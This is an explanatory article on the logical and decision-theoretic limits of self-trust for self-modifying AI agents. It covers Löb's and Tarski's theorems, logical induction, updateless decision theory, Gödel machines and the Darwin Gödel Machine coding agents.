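The 2024 version listed several basic properties of Lean's rules as conjectures. One is that if an expression has two types, the rules count those types as equal. Carneiro had published a proof of this earlier, but then found an error in it. In the newer version, *Lean4Lean* (2026), Carneiro reports a proof that parts of the checker are correct. The work has also exposed one soundness bug, which has been fixed.

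The soundness of Lean's rules is a separate question. Carneiro showed that an older version of Lean is consistent if set theory is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. But according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a talk abstract from the POPL programming languages conference in January 2026, nobody has yet turned the soundness proof into one that a computer can check.

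The MetaCoq project does similar work for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a checker for Coq's core language that is written and verified in Coq. The checker is correct and complete, so it accepts exactly what the formal rules allow. But as *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) points out, this result assumes *normalization*, the property that simplifying a well-typed program always ends.

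Normalization is a strong assumption because it implies consistency. If it holds, any proof of a contradiction could be fully simplified, and the shape of the rules makes it easy to see that no fully simplified proof of a contradiction exists. So if Coq's full rules are consistent, Coq can't prove normalization for them. As of 2024, according to Carneiro, MetaCoq also assumed rather than verified the part of Coq that decides which recursive definitions are allowed, which had been a source of soundness bugs.

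### Arithmetic with an axiom of its own consistency

Some systems prove their own consistency, but they can't prove some basic facts about numbers. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) studies systems with an axiom that amounts to "no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in 0=1". The axiom can refer to itself by the same kind of construction as a Gödel sentence. Adding it to PA gives an inconsistent system, because the result proves its own consistency and is strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply.

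Willard avoids this by dropping assumptions about how fast numbers can grow. Ordinary arithmetic proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's systems can still express "x times y equals z", but their axioms don't guarantee that such a z exists for every x and y.

Gödel's proof manipulates the codes of proofs, which are huge numbers, so a system that can't prove that products always exist may be unable to prove that those codes exist. Repeated multiplication produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition does. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, while doubling n times gives only about n.

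How much a system has to give up depends on the kind of proof its consistency statement covers:

- Some of Willard's systems keep the axiom that sums always exist, and prove that no contradiction follows by *semantic tableaux*. This method has no rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B", so proofs can't build on earlier theorems in the usual way.
- Others prove that no contradiction follows by ordinary deduction, but they lack even the axiom that every number has a successor.

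Two results leave little room to improve on this. Building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, Robert Solovay showed that no consistent system with the successor axiom and the usual laws of addition and multiplication can prove its own consistency for ordinary deduction. Willard proved a similar limit for tableau proofs in natural systems whose axioms guarantee that any two numbers have a product.

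Many of these systems can still prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes this test", with sums and products expressed as relations. But their consistency is an axiom, so the one-line proof of it gives a doubter no new reason to believe it. Willard compares the axiom to an "almost instinctive form of faith" and accepts that this is less than a full proof. A program that used such a system to verify its successor would also have to work without the general fact that any two numbers have a product, which is a serious limitation for software verification.

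### Can PA prove its consistency in another form?

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency if consistency is stated differently. Gödel's theorem is about the single sentence Con(PA), which is a statement about code numbers. Artemov thinks Hilbert's original aim was about actual derivations, which are finite strings of symbols. On this view, consistency is a series of statements, one for each derivation D: "D doesn't end in 0=1".

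Proving a series requires a method that works for every member. Artemov's method relies on the fact that PA can't define truth for all of its statements at once, but can define it for all statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation D:

1. Find a level that covers every statement in D.
2. Using the definition of truth for that level, prove in PA that each line of D is true.
3. Since 0=1 isn't true, conclude that D doesn't end in it.

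PA can also prove that this recipe always produces a valid PA proof. Artemov counts the recipe, together with the proof that it works, as a proof of PA's consistency within PA.

The mathematics is right and doesn't contradict Gödel. The dispute is over whether it counts as a consistency proof. PA proves that for every D, PA proves "D doesn't end in 0=1". To conclude that no D ends in 0=1, PA would also need to prove that these statements are true if it can prove them. Milawa's kernel never proves this step from "provable" to "true" either.

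The formal standard is also too easy to meet. A simpler recipe checks the last line of D. If that line isn't 0=1, the recipe writes out that observation as a PA proof. If it is 0=1, then D proves a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the recipe extends D into a proof that D doesn't end in 0=1. PA can also prove that this recipe always works. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove the same for its own derivations, so a system can meet the standard while also proving that it is inconsistent.

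Artemov's recipe seems better than the simpler one because it shows why each derivation is safe, whereas the simpler one relies on a loophole. But neither is much help to a program that needs to approve a successor. The program can already check any finished derivation by reading the last line, but it has no guarantee about derivations that its successor hasn't produced yet.

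## Can an agent trust its successor without a proof?

People rely on their own future judgement without proving that it is sound. They expect it to be right most of the time, and that is usually enough to act on. An agent that reasons with probabilities could perhaps trust its successor in the same way and so avoid the Löbian obstacle. But it would need beliefs about its own beliefs, and self-reference causes problems there too.

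### Tarski's theorem

The most direct way to express trust in a successor would be "everything it believes is true". Arithmetic can't state this, because it has no formula for truth. Suppose it had a formula True(x) such that True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every statement A. The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "is not true", gives a sentence L with

L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

But True(⌜L⌝) is also equivalent to L, so L is equivalent to its own negation, a contradiction. Alfred Tarski published this theorem in 1933. Its proof adapts the Liar paradox and works for any language that has negation and is expressive enough for the diagonal lemma. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

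One response is to build a tower of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes a paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who found the second option unsatisfying. No formula in such a language can test whether a sentence lacks a truth value, and many useful sentences lack one along with the paradoxical ones. Christiano and his co-authors proposed that a language could instead contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

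### Being almost right about oneself

Let P give a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It should be *coherent*, which means that it obeys the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Ideally it would also be exactly right about itself. For all fractions a and b,

a < P(A) < b if and only if P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why no P can do this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain that P(G) is below 1, so it is certain of G. That makes P(G) equal to 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of G, so it is certain that P(G) is below 1. By the principle, P(G) must then be below 1, which is also a contradiction.

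Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction: if P(A) is strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it is. P(G) can then be 1. The system is certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, but also that it is below 1. This last belief is false, but the error is smaller than any positive number.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a less extreme example, the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if the system assigns it 29% and false if the system assigns it 30%. The system assigns it exactly 30%. It also assigns a 30% chance that this probability is slightly under 30%, and a 70% chance that it is 30% or more. But it assigns probability 1 to the claim that the value is between 29.99% and 30.001%.

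The proof that such a P exists matches each coherent assignment with all the coherent assignments that describe it correctly in this sense. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one assignment is matched with itself. No program can compute such a P. Anyone who could compute a coherent P to any accuracy could go through the statements of arithmetic one by one, adding either the statement or its negation, whichever they first found to have positive probability together with those already added. The result would be a complete, consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

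The system also can't know that it is reliable in this way. It is certain that P(G) is below 1. But if P were coherent and obeyed the principle for every sentence, P would be certain that P(G) < 1, and so certain of G, making P(G) equal to 1. The system therefore gives zero probability to P having both properties, although P does have them. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states a limit of this kind.

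The 2013 result weakened Tarski's limit without producing an agent that could use it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved, because resolving it would take a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. Work on Tarski's limit has continued. *Infinitesimally False* revives a theory of truth based on Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be true to a degree.

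### Logical inductors

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a computable version, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each "day" as it runs for longer and more proofs become available. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

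Logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs. Very roughly, the self-trust theorem is

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". Suppose a logical inductor doubts a statement today. Asked how likely the statement would be if the inductor were later to become more than 95% confident of it, it answers with at least about 95%.

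This is stronger than expecting one's beliefs to stay the same on average. Suppose a reasoner gives A a 50% chance, but expects that tomorrow it will be certain A is true if A is false, and certain A is false if A is true. The probability it expects to give A tomorrow is still 50% on average, yet it expects to be wrong. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses a case like this to explain why self-trust needs a separate theorem.

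The self-trust theorem also gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs, for the same reason as before. Let A be the sentence "my future probability for A will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that this probability will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that A is false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A about a 50% chance.

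A logical inductor still does not prove its own soundness. If it is based on PA, the probability it assigns to PA's consistency converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns to there being no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Garrabrant and colleagues link the remaining uncertainty about consistency in general to non-standard numbers.

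Two further differences matter for self-editing. The later beliefs come from the same algorithm after more computation, so the theorem doesn't cover a successor with a different algorithm. The guarantee is also about the long run, and it puts no useful bound on the error on any particular day, such as the day the agent has to decide about an edit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it makes no decisions.

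### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would have to be something like this: a system that proves "if I give A at least 90% probability, then A is true" also proves A.

A contradiction, ⊥, is a counterexample. If a system can prove that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives ⊥ less than 90% probability. It can therefore prove "if I give ⊥ at least 90% probability, then ⊥ is true", because the condition is provably false. But it doesn't prove ⊥. In ordinary logic, the corresponding first step would be for T to prove that ⊥ has no proof. That statement is Con(T), which no consistent T can prove.

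If □A means "I give A at least 95% probability", Löb's own proof fails at condition P3, which requires the system to prove □A → □□A. The system can prove only that if it gives A at least 95%, it is virtually certain that it gives A at least 94.9%, or 94.99%. The margin can be as small as you like, but the proof works only if the margin is zero.

Removing an obstacle doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to trust anything, and Armstrong didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would keep its design. Demski and colleagues tried to prove such a result.

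### When does an expected-utility agent leave itself alone?

The agents Demski and colleagues study choose the action with the highest expected utility and don't need to prove anything about it. They follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, you should keep your money once you see heads. A UDT agent pays, because before the flip a policy of paying was worth $45 on average. An agent that already acts this way has less reason to edit itself to bind its future choices.

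UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, picks a complete policy in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects utility, this agent never strictly prefers to edit itself, because every policy that includes edits has an equivalent that behaves the same without them. But the agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later one. This conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent's approval of its successor shouldn't depend on predicting the successor's choices.

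The earlier version, UDT 1.0, picks its response to each situation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. The agent would then find an edit that forced both choices to be green very attractive.

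The main theorem of Demski and colleagues is that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* An edit changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and the new response isn't itself an edit.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Making the edit is worth the same as pretending to make it, if the agent would give the new response anyway.
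- *Action Coordination.* The later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination of actions now and later.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though not of what it will choose.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent values leaving a choice to its later self at least as highly as the best specific option it can name now.

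Suppose the tank-controlling agent could edit itself to force its later response to be "close the valve", and the best combination of actions now and later is worth 8. The edit is then worth at most 8, so if leaving the choice open is also worth 8, the agent has no reason to make it. But if slight doubts about its later self lead the agent to value the open choice at 7.5, forcing the response looks better.

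Under these assumptions, the agent keeps its decision rule without knowing what it will choose or proving that its choices will be good. Like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, it would keep the rule just as firmly if its utility function were badly chosen. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a better successor. Thinking time carries no penalty in this model, so an edit that only makes the agent think faster has no value.

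Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge weaknesses. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's framework would make these well defined, but it is uncomputable. They would prefer to use logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for deciding what to have committed to in advance.

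### Allowing for errors about the successor

A 2026 paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about its later choices. If the agent undervalues them by at most ε, no edit looks more than ε better to it than leaving itself unchanged. The rest of the proof does not increase this error. In the valve example, ε is 0.5.

The paper then considers agents that learn the values of their actions over many rounds, and proves that their average error approaches zero. Such an agent could still make occasional errors forever. For example, if it made an error of size 1 on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make 20 errors in the first million rounds, an average of 0.00002 per round. This may be fine for choices that recur, but it is much less reassuring if one of the errors is an edit that the agent can't undo.

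Strong assumptions remain, including one in the main version that what the agent does now gives no information about what it will do later. Without this assumption, the agent can undervalue a good action. Suppose action X is worth 0.9 if a good response follows and 0.2 if a bad one does, while action Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1. X is better whichever response follows. But if choosing X indicates that the bad response will follow and choosing Y indicates the good one, the agent values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8. The paper offers ways to drop this assumption, such as requiring the agent to explore.

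The paper also assumes that the truly best action isn't a self-modifying one, which is close to the theorem's conclusion. The theorem therefore mostly shows that the agent's estimates come to agree with this assumption. That is useful for a learning agent, but it doesn't explain why leaving itself unmodified should be best.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Sceptics argue that real agents never needed certainty about themselves. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without proofs, and it isn't obvious why an AI should be different. Engineers routinely verify programs even though no method works for every program, and an AI could choose edits that are easy to check. On this view, the Löbian obstacle rules out one naive strategy, and an AI should use a better one.

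Defenders of the research reply that an AI might edit its own code a very large number of times. Over that many edits, they argue, careful but imperfect reasoning would either let its values drift or leave it too unsure to continue, and formal proof is the only method they know of that could give enough confidence. They add that nobody can check the millionth version in detail at the start, so trust has to come from a general argument that each version approves only safe successors, and the agent has to be able to use that argument too.

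The risk of serious, lasting damage grows with the number of edits. If each edit independently has a chance e of causing such damage, the chance that 1,000 edits all avoid it is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Risk per edit | Chance that all 1,000 go well |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% (about 1 in 23,000) |
| 0.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% |
| 0.001% | 99.0% |

A reviewer who is right 99% of the time is very good by human standards but far too unreliable to approve a billion edits. For a 99% chance of getting through that many without a mistake, the risk per edit would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors doesn't help with this calculation because it doesn't give the risk for any particular edit.

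An expected-utility agent may not want that much confidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that each edit has a 1% chance of reducing everything the agent values to zero and otherwise increases it by 2%. The expected value rises by 0.98% per edit. After 1,000 edits, it is about 17,000 times the original, although the agent has almost certainly lost everything it values. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, it will still accept all 1,000 edits.

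But the table assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If a later test catches 99% of bad edits and restores a saved copy, a per-edit risk of 0.1% falls to 0.001%, and the chance of success over 1,000 edits rises from 36.8% to 99.0%. This works only if the bad edits leave the test and the saved copy intact. The per-edit risk can also fall over time. If the nth edit has a risk of 1% divided by n², the total risk stays below 1.7% however many edits there are, but the thousandth edit can have only a 1 in 100 million chance of being bad.

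Proof doesn't bring the risk to zero either. The axioms could be false, the checker could have a bug, or the designers could have specified the wrong property, in which case every valid proof would establish the wrong thing. Proof is attractive because the edits largely share these risks. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms, checker or specification is flawed, and proofs settle everything else, the probability that all 1,000 edits go well is about 99%. If each edit instead carried an independent 1% risk, that probability would be about 1 in 23,000.

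This is a good argument for proving edits safe, but it doesn't show that an agent must overcome the Löbian obstacle. A fixed checker can require a proof for each edit, and Milawa can even replace its checker without proving itself sound. The obstacle matters for an agent that will let a successor approve future edits only with a proof that the successor's approvals will be right. Designers can avoid building such an agent, as the sceptics say, but they must then keep part of the approval process fixed or limit how it can change.

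## What happens if a program rewrites itself only when it can prove a gain?

Milawa can replace its proof checker, but the test that a new checker has to pass never changes. The *Gödel machine*, a general problem solver that Schmidhuber (2003) designed in *Gödel Machines*, may rewrite all of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite will bring more reward, or more of whatever else the designers choose to measure, than carrying on as before. The proof is not about whether the machine's reasoning is sound.

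### What the machine starts with

The machine runs for T steps. Its starting software has two parts, which share the processor. The *solver* interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making. A utility function u expresses the goal, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to step T.

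The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the software:

- *Hardware:* how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- *Initial state:* the complete starting software, including the searcher and these axioms.
- *Environment:* what the designers assume about future inputs, which may be as little as a set of probability distributions that contains the true one.
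- *Reward and utility:* which inputs count as reward, what each computation costs, and how to add everything up.
- *Mathematics:* the usual axioms for arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols.

The initial-state axioms may look circular, but a program can contain a description of itself, as a quine does.

The searcher runs short programs, called *proof techniques*, that write proofs. This is quicker than going through all proofs in order of length, because a short program can write a very long proof. Techniques with a higher prior probability, usually the shorter ones, get more time. In the tenth round of the search, a technique with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step.

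A technique can add a line to a proof by copying an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording what some part of memory contains at a given time. These instructions can't add an unjustified line, so a finished proof needs no separate check. Formal proofs don't usually include records of memory, but they are useful here because running a program is often the quickest way to find out what it outputs. Some values are hard to record accurately. For example, the instruction pointer, which holds the location of the next instruction, changes while the machine is reading it. The machine can sometimes deduce such a value from its code instead.

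### One rewrite, from proof to execution

The searcher is looking for a *target theorem*, which has the form

u(state at time t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at time t₁ with the switch off).

If the switch is on, the machine starts running a proposed new program; otherwise it keeps running its current software, which includes the search for other rewrites.

Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that rewards every press of a lever, and a solver that begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose the machine's life lasts 1,000,000 steps, each press takes one step and earns 1, and the set-up phase lasts until step 600,000. A rewrite could then go like this:

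1. A proof technique writes the program "press the lever forever" into scratch memory and names it as the proposed replacement.
2. It proves that switching takes 100 steps, so a switch at step 5,000 earns 994,900.
3. It follows the searcher's code far enough to prove that, without this switch, no other program could take over before step 5,200. Leaving the switch off therefore earns at most 994,800.
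4. The target theorem follows, with t₁ = 5,000.
5. A checking routine confirms that the last line of the proof has the right form and that there is still time before step 5,000. It turns the switch on, waits for step 5,000 to pass, and hands control to the new program.
6. The new program overwrites the old software.

The program can overwrite everything except a few places that the hardware controls, such as the clock. In this example it can delete the proof searcher too, because no later discovery could improve on pressing the lever.

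In most environments, Schmidhuber expects the machine to keep its proof searcher but speed up parts of it or change the order in which it tries proofs. The machine might also add proved theorems to its axioms to save time, or spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. Marcus Hutter's earlier universal problem solvers also search for proofs, but they can't change their searcher, so they never get rid of the enormous fixed computing time it requires.

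A faster searcher doesn't remove the limits of computability. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the searcher as one more piece of changeable memory. It distinguishes proving a gain in utility from proving that the machine can now decide questions it couldn't decide before.

### In what sense is the rewrite optimal?

According to Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. If the machine doesn't rewrite itself now, the search continues, so the utility of not rewriting already takes into account every rewrite the search would later find. A proof that rewriting now is better is therefore also a proof that it is better than waiting for any of those later rewrites.

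The same reasoning applies to the worry that one rewrite might make the next one worse, because expected utility covers everything up to step T, including the rewrites that the new program later makes.

The term "globally optimal" overstates this result. Suppose rewrite A would yield 60 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life, and rewrite B would yield 90 if the machine installed it now. By the time the searcher found B, however, only 50 units would be left to gain. If the machine can prove that waiting is worth less than 60, it installs A, which is globally optimal under the theorem even though a different starting searcher might have found B first.

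The theorem is also relative to the axioms, so it applies to the real world only if they are true. Consistency is not enough, because if the lever is broken, an axiom that each press earns 1 can still be consistent with the others, and the machine will prove that it should start pressing.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) calls logical certainty an illusion for agents that must prove a gain before rewriting themselves, because any proof about future observations rests on assumed probabilities and the agent's memory may be faulty. Schmidhuber partly allows for this by sketching a version of his design for unreliable hardware, in which theorems hold only with some probability.

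Finally, the result is relative to the machine's utility function. The machine can replace that function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. It therefore won't switch to a function that gives reward without any achievement. Like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, it would be just as unlikely to replace a function that its designers got wrong.

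### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and for some environments and utility functions it will never prove a target theorem. In other cases a proof exists, but the machine lacks the time or memory to find it. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks humans can't do much either when a rewrite has no proof of usefulness. But people often improve programs by trying changes out, and they can adopt an axiom that the machine lacks.

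No gate that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete, as an earlier section explained. A gate that accepts only proved gains is sound if its axioms are, so it has to be incomplete. Moser and colleagues argue that it misses infinitely many real improvements. With their simplest score, which is 1 for a program that outputs 1 on input 0 and 0 for any other program, the argument goes as follows:

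1. By going through all proofs, a program can list every gain the gate would accept. The provable gains are therefore computably enumerable.
2. Suppose the list contained every real gain. Take a candidate q that outputs 1. Replacing p with q is a gain exactly when p never outputs 1.
3. To find out whether any given p ever outputs 1, one could run p while watching the list for "replacing p with q is a gain". One or the other would eventually happen, which would decide an undecidable question. So the list misses some real gains.
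4. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them by hand and complete the list, which is impossible. So it misses infinitely many.

With this score, when a candidate q outputs 1, a record of its run proves that it does. But the gate can't always prove that the current program p fails. It accepts every real improvement on p if it can prove this, and none otherwise. Without that proof, the machine keeps p, even though p will run forever without an answer.

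With other scores, the difficulty is proving how well the candidate will perform. Suppose a program scores 1 if it keeps a water tank from ever overflowing. For infinitely many controllers that do this, the gate can't prove that they do. This may matter less than it seems, because a rejected program can have an equivalent that is easy to verify. For example, a controller might flood the tank if it ever finds a contradiction in the gate's axioms. If the axioms are sound, it never will, but the gate can't prove that. The gate can still accept the same controller with that instruction removed.

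However, some gains can't be proved for any program that would achieve them. Suppose we list the programs that the axioms prove will answer every input, and let g(n) be one more than the nth program's answer to n. A program can compute g, but no program on the list does, because if the nth program did, its answer to n would have to be one more than itself. If the job is to compute g for every n, the machine can never prove that any program does it.

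These examples all involve unlimited running time. Schmidhuber points out that a machine with a finite lifetime deals with a finite number of events, so the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to it. If its lifetime T is known and the environment axioms give exact probabilities as fractions, a target theorem compares two finite sums, and calculating them from the axioms would settle it. But the calculation would usually take far longer than the machine's lifetime, so the main limit on such a machine is time rather than incompleteness.

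### Does the Löbian obstacle apply?

The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied must establish that a successor's logic can be trusted. The Gödel machine only has to prove which of two options has the higher expected utility, so Hibbard classes it with utility-maximising agents. One might hope this difference is enough to avoid the obstacle.

A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove a gain. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine can't show in general that another Gödel machine with the same axioms would make good rewrites later, because it can't prove those axioms consistent. They also argue that it can't prove any option strictly better than continuing to search for proofs. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case the search might find a "proof" that happens to install the best possible program.

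The second argument doesn't hold in every case. In the lever example, switching at step 5,000 earns 994,900, and leaving the switch off earns at most 994,800, even if the searcher later installs a perfect program. The machine can prove this gain without assuming that its future proofs are correct.

But the obstacle affects an example that Schmidhuber suggests may be easy, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher lets the machine act on its proofs sooner, which is a gain if the rewrites it proves useful really are useful, but a loss if they are harmful. To prove that the speed-up is a gain, the machine would need to prove that its target theorems are true whenever it can prove them. By Löb's theorem, it can't do this in general. So deleting the searcher may be easier to justify than improving it, even though the design's main novelty is that it can improve its searcher.

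None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites the machine makes. The theorem holds even if the machine never proves a target theorem and so never rewrites itself.

One way around the obstacle, mentioned in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to restrict which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. This gives up the idea that the machine can change any part of its code.

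Hibbard argues instead that an agent doesn't need a theory about infinitely many objects, because physics suggests that the observable universe will hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. A theory about a fixed, finite set of objects is consistent and complete, because one can settle any statement by checking every case. It also can't express its own consistency, which is a statement about infinitely many proofs, so he concludes that neither Gödel's second theorem nor the Löbian obstacle applies.

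Such a theory can't express "everything my successor proves is true" either, so the machine can't prove this within the theory. The machine would have to check the successor's possible behaviour case by case, and Hibbard accepts that an agent inside the universe may not have the resources for this.

### Why nobody has built one

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) reported that nobody had implemented the Gödel machine in the ten years since Schmidhuber, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed it. The paper identified several obstacles. Nobody had shown how to design a starting solver and utility function general enough for realistic tasks. The program would need either very powerful axioms, which take great foresight to write, or a proof search that probably requires too much computation to run. Each proof would also have to cover all later rewrites,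 which the paper called "extremely hard indeed". The design is also so abstract that it doesn't indicate which part of the program to improve.

The time the search takes is easy to underestimate. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, which is roughly one divided by the technique's prior probability. For a technique only 100 bits long, that factor is about 10³⁰. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, finding it could take around 10³³ steps, or 40 million billion years at a billion steps a second.

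This obstacle has probably shrunk, because the optimality theorem allows any initial proof searcher and automated provers are far better now than they were in 2003. The machine's search may never succeed, but every part of the machine is an ordinary program, so calling its guarantees uncomputable, as Zhang and colleagues do, is misleading.

Even with a better prover, the designers would still have to supply the axioms. For a program that writes emails, they would need a formal description of what people will ask for and how they will react to the answers, accurate enough for a proof based on it to be meaningful. In learning systems, most of the evidence about whether a change helps comes from noisy trials. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for replacing the proof with a statistical test. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving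 systems have generally dropped the requirement for proof.

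## How do AI systems that rewrite their own code decide what to keep?

Most systems that rewrite themselves today are coding agents. A coding agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the ordinary program around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools and runs its commands. The agent can edit its scaffold like any other code. To decide which edits to keep, the system usually runs the new version on programming tasks and counts how many it solves. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it proves nothing about an edit beforehand.

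An early example, *Gödel Agent* (2024), replaces its own functions in memory while it runs, a technique called monkey patching. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Gödel Agent the first self-referential agent framework built on a language model. After each round, the agent itself judges whether its logic has improved. Later systems mostly use tests for this.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

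*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting whole files. The agent could edit all of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but the underlying language model and the program that ran the search stayed fixed.

The search ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each:

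1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest candidates attempt another 140.
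5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

This is a weak gate, because a child doesn't have to beat its parent. Scores matter later, when the program picks parents. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

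The weak gate was useful. The best agent descends from two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. The edits were fairly mundane. One replaced the command that overwrote a whole file with one that swaps one piece of text for another and fails if the old text occurs more than once. Another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

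Some of these edits also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the search, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the original by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points with two different Claude models, or about three tasks out of 225. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence of generality too, but such small gains seem to be weak evidence.

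### Does it help that the editor improves too?

The researchers hoped that a system that codes better would also be better at editing itself. To test this, they ran versions of the search with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
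| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the original agent made every edit, compared with 30 points for the full system, so most of the gain didn't depend on the editor improving. Keeping an archive mattered more, since the search that kept only its latest working agent made almost no progress.

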